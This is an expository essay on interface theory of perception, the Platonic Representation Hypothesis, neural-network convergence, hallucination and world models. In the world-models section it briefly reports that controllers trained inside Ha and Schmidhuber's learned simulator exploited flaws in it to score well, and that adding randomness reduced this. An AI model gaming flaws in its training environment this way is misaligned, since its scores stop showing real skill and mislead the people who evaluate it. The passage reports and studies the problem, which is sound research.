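*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* makes a more general argument that bears directly on structure. A payoff function assigns a payoff to each state of the world. Prakash and colleagues argue that selection can favour perception that preserves a structure only if the payoff function also preserves that structure. They then ask how many of all possible payoff functions do so.

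Take n states in order, such as levels of salt, and m possible payoffs, also in order. Each state can have any of the m payoffs, so there are mⁿ functions. A function preserves the order if the payoff never falls as the level rises. To specify such a function, it is enough to say how many states get each payoff, because the lowest states must get the lowest payoffs. The number of ways to do this is the binomial coefficient

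C(n + m − 1, n).

With five states and five payoffs, that is 126 of 3,125 functions, or about 4 per cent. With ten of each, it is 92,378 of 10 billion, or fewer than one in 100,000.

Prakash and colleagues count slightly differently. They exclude functions that never reach the highest payoff, reasoning that no strategy could do very well under them, which leaves mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ functions. They count 2 × C(n + m − 2, m − 1) of these as order-preserving, presumably because they also accept functions that never rise. This is reasonable, since a reversed scale still keeps things in order.

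| States and payoffs | All functions | Never fall | Functions that reach the highest payoff | Order-preserving, on the paper's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 3,125 | 126 (4.0%) | 2,101 | 140 (6.7%) |
| 10 and 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 92,378 (0.0009%) | 6,513,215,599 | 97,240 (0.0015%) |

If this explains the factor of two, the paper's count includes one function twice, the one that gives every state the highest payoff. The result holds either way, because the proportion still shrinks towards zero as the numbers of states and payoffs grow together.

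The paper contains similar theorems for three other structures. Permutation groups describe the ways of rearranging a set of objects. Cyclic groups describe steps that eventually lead back to the start, like turning a wheel one spoke at a time. Measurable spaces specify which events have probabilities. In each case, the proportion of payoff functions that preserve the structure goes to zero, with some exceptions for measurable spaces. For cyclic groups, the number of payoff functions that preserve the structure is the greatest common divisor of the number of states and the number of payoffs, so with ten of each there are only ten.

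The result for cyclic groups shows why the link between payoffs and perception matters. Payoffs would preserve the structure of a turning wheel only if they also went round in a circle, and nobody would expect food or safety to do that. But to get the fruit on a branch, a monkey may need to see how far the branch has turned. The theorems are about payoff functions alone, as Prakash and colleagues emphasise, so they have implications for perception only if perception has to copy the payoffs.

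### Are all payoff functions equally likely?

The counting argument also assumes that every payoff function is equally probable. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice. They say anyone who prefers another weighting has to explain why the logic of natural selection requires it, and they doubt that anyone can.

The examples from Hoffman's group give a reason to weight payoff functions differently. Oxygen, blood sugar and ultraviolet light all have payoffs that rise to a peak and then fall. With five states and five payoffs, 791 functions, about a quarter of the total, never rise again once they have fallen, and these include all the single-peaked ones. With ten of each, there are 7,963,384, or fewer than one in a thousand. Nearly all the rest jump up and down haphazardly. So if all payoff functions were equally likely, the single-peaked kind that Hoffman's group describes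 as common would hardly ever occur.

Berke and colleagues add that perceiving salt would be useless to a frog if similar levels did not usually have similar payoffs. Any property that animals have evolved to perceive is therefore likely to have fairly smooth payoffs, which undermines the claim that the probability of accurate perception is zero. But smoothness alone does not show that evolution favours accurate perception, because a smooth payoff function that peaks in the middle does not preserve order, as in the example of the frog's eggs.

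Another objection is that many payoff functions come close to preserving the order, so perception should too. Prakash and colleagues reply that these functions also come close to preserving countless structures that the world does not have. That reply is fair if closeness is the only reason to expect perception to preserve a structure. But they acknowledge that they have not studied every relevant structure, and they leave out topology, which concerns what is near what. If payoffs are smooth, neighbouring levels of salt have neighbouring payoffs, even though the payoffs do not preserve the order of the levels.

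### Animals with more than one thing to do

In 2015 the psychologist Barton Anderson raised a practical problem for the frog that sees the freshest and saltiest pools as the same colour. If its own pool turns red, it knows that something is wrong but not whether to look for fresher or saltier water. Animals constantly have to correct such imbalances. Anderson concluded that peaked payoffs are a reason to *preserve* order. The frog needs to perceive how salty the water is and to prefer the middle of the range.

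In Martínez's model, a perceiver compares three resources. It detects a cue from each, with a value between 0 and 1, and represents it with one of four signals. It chooses the resource with the highest-ranked signal. Hoffman is right when there is a single payoff curve with its peak at 0.5. In that case, the best order-preserving way of assigning signals earns 0.48 on average, and the best interface earns 0.67.

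Martínez then changes the model to resemble some bark beetles, which choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. The payoff is highest when the smell is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light trees. The beetle sees the colour separately. An interface that fits only one kind of tree gets a payoff of about 0.40, and one designed to fit both gets 0.44. An order-preserving perceiver gets 0.66, because it can choose the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones. The part of the beetle that detects smell has no information about which strength is best, so its most useful signal is how strong the smell is.

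Order-preserving perception keeps this advantage as long as the peaks are more than roughly one standard deviation apart, but the interface does better when the curves mostly overlap. Because the model has only one cue and two contexts, it shows that usefulness *can* favour an accurate order, not how often it does.

Berke and colleagues tested many more tasks by simulating evolution. Their agents chose among resources numbered 1 to 11, each of which they saw as either red or green. An agent counted as veridical if a single boundary separated its colours, for example with 1 to 5 red and 6 to 11 green. Only about 1 per cent of possible agents meet this condition. Each simulation began with 1,000 random agents, which made 100 choices per generation and left offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Before each choice, the simulation drew a payoff function from a fixed set. The agent knew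 which function applied but could not change which resources looked red.

In Berke and colleagues' simulations, the most common type of agent after 1,500 generations was veridical in 8 per cent of runs with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five, most with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. How much the payoff functions differed mattered more than how many there were. With two that barely overlapped, veridical agents came to dominate in every run, and with two that overlapped by about half, they dominated in 91 per cent. The researchers excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall, because including them would have made the result trivial.

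The simulations assume that perception doesn't change with an animal's goals. If a stick looked completely different depending on whether someone wanted firewood or a weapon, each goal could have its own interface. There is some evidence for the assumption. People who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal still see one as longer. But psychologists disagree about how far the assumption holds, and Berke and colleagues present their argument as conditional on it. They also note that perceivers with more dimensions of experience than tasks could devote a separate dimension to each task. Interface theory may therefore describe animals with few goals better than it describes people.

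Neighbouring resources also had similar payoffs in these simulations, so the agents' colours grouped things useful in similar ways. If an animal's payoffs varied smoothly along some other relation, it would presumably evolve to perceive that relation instead. Smell may have evolved this way, if noses group molecules by the fruit they come from.

### Keeping things distinct and keeping them in order

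Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, provided a mathematical theory of perception with many tasks in 2026. An *encoding* assigns a percept to each state of the world and stays the same for every task. For any two states w₁ and w₂, the theory defines

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average over all tasks f of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²,

with commoner tasks counting for more. If this number is zero, the two states have the same payoff in practically every task, and an animal loses nothing by perceiving them as the same. If it is above zero, perceiving them as the same has a cost. An encoding that keeps apart every pair with a cost is "ecologically veridical", and animals with enough percepts do best with an encoding of this kind.

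Suppose the frog also eats larvae that thrive in fresh water, so that for feeding the five levels of salt, from freshest to saltiest, are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The freshest and saltiest pools are equally bad for laying eggs, so with egg-laying alone σ² for this pair is zero, which is Hoffman's case. Their values for feeding differ by 4, so if the two tasks are equally common, σ² is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, and the frog no longer benefits from seeing them as the same colour. Adding tasks can create new distinctions that matter, but it can't remove any.

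Dalla Riva also proves that, when mutation and selection act on a very large population, it moves towards the best encoding that mutations can reach, which may not be the best one possible. In simulations with 11 states and 11 percepts, about 63 per cent of agents kept all the states apart when the tasks clearly distinguished every pair. When some pairs differed very little in payoff, almost no agents kept all the states apart, because mutations merged those pairs faster than selection could separate them again. Yet these populations made the smallest errors in estimating payoffs, so good performance is poor evidence that an animal perceives everything accurately.

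Ecological veridicality is a weaker condition than a match between spaces. It requires different percepts for different states, but it doesn't matter which percept goes with which state. The frog could see the five levels of salt as green, violet, red, yellow and blue, in that order, and still be ecologically veridical, even though more similar levels wouldn't look more alike. Prakash and colleagues mention a man with synaesthesia, Michael Watson, for whom mint felt like tall, cool columns of glass. Sensations like these could distinguish flavours, and Helmholtz would have accepted them as signs, but that doesn't show that similar feelings go with similar flavours.

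The frog may not preserve order even when it has too few percepts and must merge some levels. If it has four percepts for the five levels, it should merge the pair with the smallest σ². For two neighbouring levels, σ² is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. For levels 2 and 4 it is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the frog should see those two as the same and the level between them as different, which breaks the order. If feeding were twice as common as egg-laying, merging two neighbours would be better, with a σ² of 2 compared with about 2.7 for levels 2 and 4. Having several tasks therefore puts the crudest interfaces at a disadvantage, but whether experience preserves the world's order depends on which tasks an animal has and how often it faces them.

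Real animals are bound to perceive some different things as the same, because perception takes energy. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) models fitness as a balance between the errors an organism makes and the resources it needs to process enough information to avoid them. In that model, organisms in increasingly complex environments tend towards the threshold between high-fidelity and low-fidelity perception. This is another reason to expect experience to lose detail, which a structure-preserving map allows as long as the losses don't change the order.

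### Does the argument undermine itself?

Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, breeding animals and analysing DNA. If perception gives us no information about the structure of the world, it is unclear why these observations should convince anyone that animals evolved. Interface theory starts from the premise that they did, so it seems to undermine the evidence for its own premise.

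Prakash and colleagues answer that their argument needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory: variation, selection and retention. Some writers have applied this "Universal Darwinism" to music, languages and institutions, so it doesn't presuppose DNA or organisms. The reply is convincing for the theorems, which are mathematics and would be true in any world, but weaker for the conclusion about people. Applying the theorems to human perception requires believing that selection produced it and that the payoffs were of the relevant kind. The evidence for both beliefs comes from observations, such as that too much oxygen is as deadly as too little.

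A better defence would treat the argument as a reductio, which derives a contradiction from an opponent's own premises. People who trust their senses also believe in evolution. If evolution makes accurate perception almost impossible, those beliefs conflict, whether or not Hoffman is entitled to believe in evolution himself. But a reductio doesn't establish a positive theory, so it could not show that space-time is a desktop. It also depends on the step from evolution to inaccurate perception, which assumed that all payoff functions are equally likely and that perception copies a single one of them.

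Interface theorists such as Prakash and colleagues still accept that sounds with greater measured pressure are louder, and that this relation preserves order. But they suggest that people also perceive the instrument's reading. On their view, the correspondence may hold between two sets of observations, neither of which need resemble the world as it is when nobody observes it.

Anderson thinks "veridical" can sensibly mean only that observations correspond to each other, because nobody can compare experience with a world that no one has observed. For example, the pitch we hear from a tuning fork matches its measured speed of vibration. Hoffman and his colleagues can accept that match and still insist that the tuning fork is an icon.

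## Whether neural networks converge on the structure of the world

If people can check their observations only against other observations, it would help to have observers of a very different kind. Artificial neural networks are one candidate, because training, rather than natural selection, shaped them. If networks trained in very different ways still represented the same things as similar, the world might be the reason.

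*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained for different tasks, on different data and on different media such as images and text, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Reality here means the events that produce the data, and a statistical model of reality captures how likely those events are to occur in various combinations. A photograph of an apple and a sentence describing it both record the same thing, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on sentences should come to represent it in similar ways. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall, which here stand for the training data.

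Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect neural networks to become more alike. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. These are also reasons to expect networks to become more like the world, but only if the tasks and data reflect it well enough.

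### Counting shared neighbours

The numbers in one network's embeddings don't correspond to those in another's, so researchers compare the relations among items instead. For example, they may ask whether an apple is as close to an orange in one network as in the other.

Suppose a vision network processes photographs of five things and a language network processes captions for the same photographs. The table gives invented results for each thing's two nearest neighbours.

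| Item | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | tomato, orange | orange, tomato | 1 |
| Orange | apple, tomato | apple, tomato | 1 |
| Tomato | apple, fire engine | apple, orange | 0.5 |
| Fire engine | bus, tomato | bus, apple | 0.5 |
| Bus | fire engine, orange | fire engine, apple | 0.5 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.7. This is only 0.2 above what chance would give, because two random choices of two neighbours out of four would share half their members on average. The score also doesn't measure how far apart the items are, so the tomato could be twice as far from the apple in one network as in the other without changing the score.

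In the main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, and compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, with scores of up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

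### Learning what occurs together

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which networks would have to converge. The world consists of separate events, and each kind of event leaves exactly one kind of record in each medium, such as one image and one word. Some events tend to occur close together. *Pointwise mutual information* measures how much more often two events do so than they would by chance:

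PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that two nearby events are a and b. Suppose red and orange each make up 10 per cent of events. If they were unrelated, 1 per cent of nearby pairs would be red followed by orange. If the real figure is 4 per cent, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. If only 0.5 per cent of pairs are red followed by an equally common green, their PMI is log 0.5, or about −0.7.

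Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of records that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that such a network does best when the similarity between two records' embeddings equals the records' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Since each event has one image and one word, two images occur together exactly as often as the corresponding words. A network trained on the images would therefore learn the same similarities as one trained on the words.

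The argument avoids Newman's objection because it specifies the relation in advance. The relation is which things occur together, the same one Helmholtz thought sensations preserve. But things that occur together, such as bread and butter, need not be alike. How often things occur together in a set of records also depends on where the records come from. For example, red and buses would appear together more often in street photographs taken only in London than in ones taken all over the world.

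Real records don't meet the one-to-one condition. The word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, and it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their media carry the same information. In support, they found that longer captions increased agreement between language and vision models.

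### Colours from pixels and words

To test the idea on real data, Huh and colleagues built maps of colour from images and from text. For the image map, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, no more than four pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs. They calculated the PMI of each pair of colours and used multidimensional scaling to turn the results into a three-dimensional map. For the text maps, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and measured the distances between their embeddings in each of two language models. They then rotated, rescaled and, where necessary, flipped each map to fit CIELAB, a standard colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal perceived differences. All the maps had roughly the same layout.

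The result is especially striking for the pixels. The procedure treated each colour as a separate item, with no information about which colours had similar pixel values, and recovered their arrangement only from which colours appear near each other.

Yet the test compares the maps with human vision, not with the reflectances of surfaces, because CIELAB models how colours look to people. Reflectances fit human colour similarity poorly unless one groups them by their effects on human eyes. The data also depend on human vision. People who can see colours wrote the text, and engineers designed cameras to record red, green and blue light because human eyes have three types of cone. Photographs therefore miss many of the differences between surfaces that people miss.

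Part of the result does seem to come from the world. Neighbouring points in a scene often belong to the same surface, whose colour varies only slightly with the light. But this would also hold for photographs from a camera that recorded ultraviolet light, as bees' eyes do. The same procedure would presumably recover the similarities among that camera's colours, which could be quite different from the similarities people see. So the test supports the view that colours that look alike to people tend to occur close together, but not the view that every observer would arrive at human colour space.

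### What the networks have in common

Four papers from 2026 re-examined the evidence from images and captions. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which larger networks can seem more alike than they are. First, measures that compare all the similarities in two networks at once, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), give higher scores to longer lists of numbers even when the numbers are random. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

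To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with the right images, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

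They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' rank at predicting text from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, but distances did not match across networks, even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near which, and they named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

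*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The shared-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts how many links two models' trees share. After calibration, this measure also rose with the models' capability, and its correlation with the neighbour score was 0.97.

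You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. The global score kept 83 per cent of its value on a tolerant setting, where a 10 per cent disagreement reduced the credit for a link by about 9 per cent. It kept 35 per cent on a stricter setting, where the same disagreement reduced the credit by about 61 per cent. The results for neighbours were almost the same, so distances seem to matter more than whether a measure is local or global.

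The agreement is also quite coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the number of neighbours at ten but searched for them in larger collections. The agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may choose another car as a car's neighbour because there are few cars. In a large one, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the score stayed stable.

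In a separate test with photographs from 1,000 categories, longer captions stopped improving agreement between vision and language models once they reached 100 to 250 words. The two kinds of model still agreed about the full order of similarities only 51 to 58 per cent as well as different vision models agreed with one another. Koepke and colleagues compare them to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it. They also found that recent language models agree with vision models less than their scores on reasoning tests would predict from the earlier trend.

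Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to all three papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the papers reach different conclusions partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest out of 1,024, so a falling score may at least partly reflect a finer test. But two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared on the finer test. Shi and colleagues also show that a minimum spanning tree, the basis of You and colleagues' global measure, always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those the models shared, so the global measure mostly repeats a local one.

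Shi and colleagues also question the calibration of CKA. They argue that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the trend with language model size kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

The best-supported finding is therefore that vision and language models sort things into similar broad groups. This falls well short of showing that they share a single model of reality, which would also require them to agree about fine distinctions and distances.

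### Attributes and word counts

Networks could agree about neighbours but not distances if they represented the same attributes but gave them different weights. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that an embedding is roughly a sum of parts, one for each attribute of the item, such as being red or being a fruit. In their account, an item has the same attributes in every network, but each network gives them its own weights and adds some noise.

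For example, suppose a network gives colour a weight of 1 and kind of thing a weight of 2. On a scale where 1 means identical, a strawberry and a cherry, both red fruits, have a similarity of 1, and a strawberry and a fire engine have a similarity of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a second network gives kind of thing a weight of 3, the strawberry and the fire engine have a similarity of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Both networks rank the cherry above the fire engine in similarity to the strawberry, but they assign the fire engine different values.

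To test the proposal, Bangachev and colleagues used another network to break each embedding into a few active features. These features usually agreed more across media than the original embeddings did. Subtracting each model's average embedding also increased agreement, as expected if some of the differences come from the model rather than the items.

They also found that language models and other text models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggests that noise falls with the square root of a word's frequency, as errors normally do when samples grow, so a word four times as common has half the noise. But a word's frequency is how often people write it, not how often the thing it names occurs, so the networks agree most about what people discuss most.

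Another result points to shared text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how four language models represent related concepts and synonyms. Concepts on the same topic formed clear clusters in three models, but synonyms that were hard to recognise from their wording did so in only one. If the models had converged on meanings, synonyms should have clustered at least as well as concepts on the same topic. The paper suggests that most of the models may have learned which words people use together, but it leaves the question open.

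### Networks that predict what happens next

Predicting the effects of actions might require networks to represent more of the world's structure. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to do this in five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and an object-pushing task. Each system had a fixed vision network, which turned images into embeddings, and a predictor, which learned to predict the next embedding after a given action. The vision networks varied, but the predictors all had the same design.

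Li and colleagues used shared neighbours to compare the other predictors with one successful reference system. In most environments, predictors that used MAE and SigLIP, two differently trained vision networks, became more like the reference over ten rounds of training. Existing similarity between the vision networks does not fully explain this, because agreement usually fell when the predictors first transformed the networks' output and often rose again with training. The team also joined parts of two trained predictors with a small adapter, and several of the combinations still planned well.

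Predictors that used ResNet, a vision network with an older design, stayed unlike the rest. They did badly at some tasks, succeeding 26 per cent of the time in the pushing task, compared with 90 per cent for the reference. In the maze, however, they succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three systems that closely resembled the reference (72 to 74 per cent). So a system can succeed at a task without resembling the others.

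This experiment is a better test than captions in one way, because the systems had to predict changes in an environment instead of human descriptions of it. But the systems shared a design, a goal and training data, any of which could have made them alike. Li and colleagues also compared the systems with one another, not with the positions of objects in the simulations, so even close agreement would not show that they matched the environment.

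### Agreement and independence

Almost everyone sees the moon as bigger near the horizon than overhead. However many people agree on this, their agreement isn't evidence that the moon shrinks as it rises, because they have similar visual systems and make the same mistake. Agreement is good evidence about the world when the observers would probably have disagreed if they were wrong.

The networks in these studies are less independent than they look, because most learned from photographs that people chose to take or text that people chose to write, and many have the same basic design. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) treats this as a reason for caution about the whole idea that networks converge on the structure of the world. It suggests that the common structure may come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information,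 or from the conditions in which humans live on Earth.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks trained on different media share a structure. They reject the claim, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues, that this shared structure represents the fundamental structure of reality. They take no position on whether it is growing, accurate, or becoming more accurate.

One of their examples is the word "dragon". In English and Portuguese, its embedding is close to those of the words for "serpent" and "monster", and images of dragons are close to images of serpents. There are no dragons, so dragons can't explain the agreement. A defender could reply that people do write about dragons and serpents together, and a statistical model of reality should include what people write. That seems right, but then part of the reality on which networks converge is human stories and habits.

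Their other main example is an experiment from John Locke. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Many descriptions of the world similarly depend on the person giving them. Networks trained on such descriptions could all agree about which things are hot, but their agreement would partly reflect how human skin senses temperature.

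A better test would use data that depends less on human senses, or compare the networks with something measured without relying on human perception or description. The comparison of the smell map with chemical reactions in living things came closer to this. Researchers can also generate data from a structure they have chosen and look for that structure inside the trained network.

### What the embeddings represent

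Even if the world did cause the agreement, that would not settle what the embeddings represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state of a system usually occurs when there is a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this state represents "a dog or a horse in poor light", and there is no error. The state is also connected to the pattern of light the dog reflects, so it is unclear why it should represent the dog and not the light.

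Comparing two networks doesn't help with this. If both mistook the horse for a dog, they would agree perfectly, and the measures of agreement would be the same whichever thing their states represented. In a related argument, *Reality and Practice* accepts that networks are converging but holds that the mathematics concerns only relations among representations and how often things occur together, so the Platonic interpretation does not follow.

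Landau and Keren think a state's function may provide the answer. A network has no evolutionary history, but on Nicholas Shea's theory, learning can also give a state a function if the state helps the system succeed. Researchers would then have to trace how later parts of the network use the state, not just measure its similarity to other states. A match between spaces doesn't require a full theory of representation, because it pairs each state with its usual cause. But researchers still have to choose whether to count the dog or the light as that cause, and a network could match one much better than the other.

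### From shared structure to shared experience

In 2024, Kawakita and colleagues compared people with two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the same method they had used to compare different groups of people. They collected similarity judgments of 93 colours from the people and the models. GPT-4's judgments aligned closely with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less well.

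We cannot infer that GPT-4 experiences colours as people do. People have written a great deal about which colours are alike, and a model can learn from this without seeing anything, just as a person blind from birth can learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. If the model receives colours as codes for amounts of red, green and blue light, the codes already contain much of the similarity structure, because engineers based them on human vision.

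Even perfect alignment with human judgments would not show that a language model has experiences. A spreadsheet of CIELAB coordinates has almost the same similarity structure as human colour experience, but nobody thinks the spreadsheet sees red. When two people's judgments align, we already have good reasons to believe that both have experiences, so the alignment is evidence about how those experiences compare. With a language model, we don't know whether there are any experiences to compare.

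Lyre holds that the quality of an experience consists in its relations to other possible experiences. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because it assumes that there is an experience and explains only what makes it one of red. A bolder structuralist could say that anything with the right relations has the experience, but would then have to accept that the spreadsheet sees red or explain which further relations it lacks, such as causal ones. Similarity judgments alone might not reveal those relations. Integrated information theory, for example, implies that the grid and map networks differ in whether they experience space, although they behave almost identically.

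Poor alignment would not show that a model has no experiences either. The judgments of colour-blind people did not align with those of people with typical colour vision, but colour-blind people still see colours.

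## What a trained model's errors show about its internal structure

Language models sometimes describe books that nobody wrote or give the wrong date for a battle. Engineers call these outputs "hallucinations", though the term doesn't imply that the models have experiences. As with people's dreams, we can ask whether an output that matches nothing real shows that the system has failed to learn the structure of the world.

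What a trained network's false output shows about its internal structure depends on why the output is false. The woman's dream of the old street didn't show her internal structure.

### Wrong, incomplete or badly used

Suppose a woman with a map gives a tourist bad directions. Her map might show a bridge that the city has pulled down, in which case the map doesn't match the city. It might leave out the district he is looking for, which doesn't make the rest of the map wrong. Or the map might be perfect and she might have mistaken the street she is on for the next one, in which case her mistake doesn't count against the map.

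What a model has learned can be wrong or incomplete. According to a survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), models repeat falsehoods from their training text, pick up contradictory claims from different sources, and give answers that used to be true. In these cases what the model has learned is wrong, although a model that repeats a popular myth may still have an accurate picture of what people write. Models also make mistakes about specialised subjects that their training text hardly covers, where what they have learned is incomplete.

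It is harder to show that a model has learned something correctly but used it badly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to do so with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 language models. One fact might be that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The team counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it when given the text that preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer questions about it without that text, in different wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?).

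The strongest models' errors came mostly from facts they had stored but could not retrieve, while small models' errors came mostly from facts they had not stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11 to 12 per cent even when they could reason first. The smallest Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the largest.

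Reasoning before answering also helped much more with encoded facts than with unencoded ones. Models designed to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect this if reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has already stored.

Most models also did worse on reverse questions, such as one that names the club and asks for the band. When Calderon and colleagues made these questions multiple-choice, the disadvantage disappeared, and they inferred that the models had stored the association in both directions. That inference isn't secure, because a model that can recall the Boardwalk from Oasis, but not the reverse, could still choose correctly from a list of bands by recalling where each one first played.

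Other researchers have looked for correct answers inside the networks by training a *probe*, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites several studies in which probes found the right answer even though the model's output was wrong.

These results are about separate facts, and a list of facts need not have much structure. A model could memorise which club each band first played at without representing how the clubs are arranged in a city. To find out whether a network has learned an arrangement, researchers need an environment whose structure they know.

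### Simulators that run without input

Some networks learn to imitate an environment and can then run with no input from it, much as a dreamer's brain does. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an early example with three parts. The first compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. The second learned to predict the next list from the current one, the agent's action and a memory of earlier events. The third, a small controller, chose the actions. When the second part received its own predictions in place of real frames, it produced a continuing game of its own, which they called a dream.

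In one experiment, the agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters shot from across a room. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned simulator's "dream" of the game, and it could then play the real one. None of the dreamed fireballs corresponded to a fireball in the game, but practising on them would have helped little unless they moved roughly like real ones. The simulator had learned enough about how the game works for the controller to survive in the real game.

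Controllers could also learn to exploit errors in the dream, because training rewarded survival there whether it came from skill or from a flaw in the simulation. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the dream more random, so that the controller could not rely on any particular flaw. Because of such exploits, a high score inside a simulator is poor evidence that the simulator is accurate, and performance in the real game is better evidence, at least about the parts of the game that affect the score.

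More recent systems use the same design with better components. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how Dreamer, a later family of simulators, represents uncertainty explicitly and uses the history of events to estimate the current state. *DreamTest* (2026) explains how the simulator inside Dreamer learns to run without observations. During training, one component estimates the hidden state of the environment from observations, while another learns to predict that estimate without the latest observation, so the second component can continue alone when the observations stop.

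Dreamer uses such imagined episodes to train agents, whereas *DreamTest* uses them to look for an agent's weaknesses. Its simulator generates an episode from a possible starting arrangement and predicts whether the agent would fail. If the simulator is wrong, it could miss a real danger or flag a situation the agent would handle well.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use the term "world model" for simulators like these, for video generators, and for systems that predict observations and actions together, and that different models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a model's error by its effect on planning rather than by how well the model fits the data. By that standard, a simulator could get the colour of every wall wrong and still have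 no error, if colour made no difference to any plan. A successful simulator therefore needs to match only the relations that matter for its tasks.

### A taxi driver without a map

A network can also make excellent predictions while its outputs, taken together, describe a place that could not exist. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes varied as traffic might vary them, and some from random walks. All proposed a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time.

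Passing this test may be weak evidence of a good map, because the test can be very easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Players may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

A stricter test, called "compression", compares two taxis that have reached the same junction by different routes and are going to the same destination. Any route open to one is open to the other, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. A perfect map scores 1. The networks scored 0.10 after training on shortest routes, 0.05 after training on shortest routes with variations, and 0.50 after training on random routes.

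When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes that the random-route network produced, they had to add streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional mistakes in using an accurate map would not explain this. When the team added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's actual streets.

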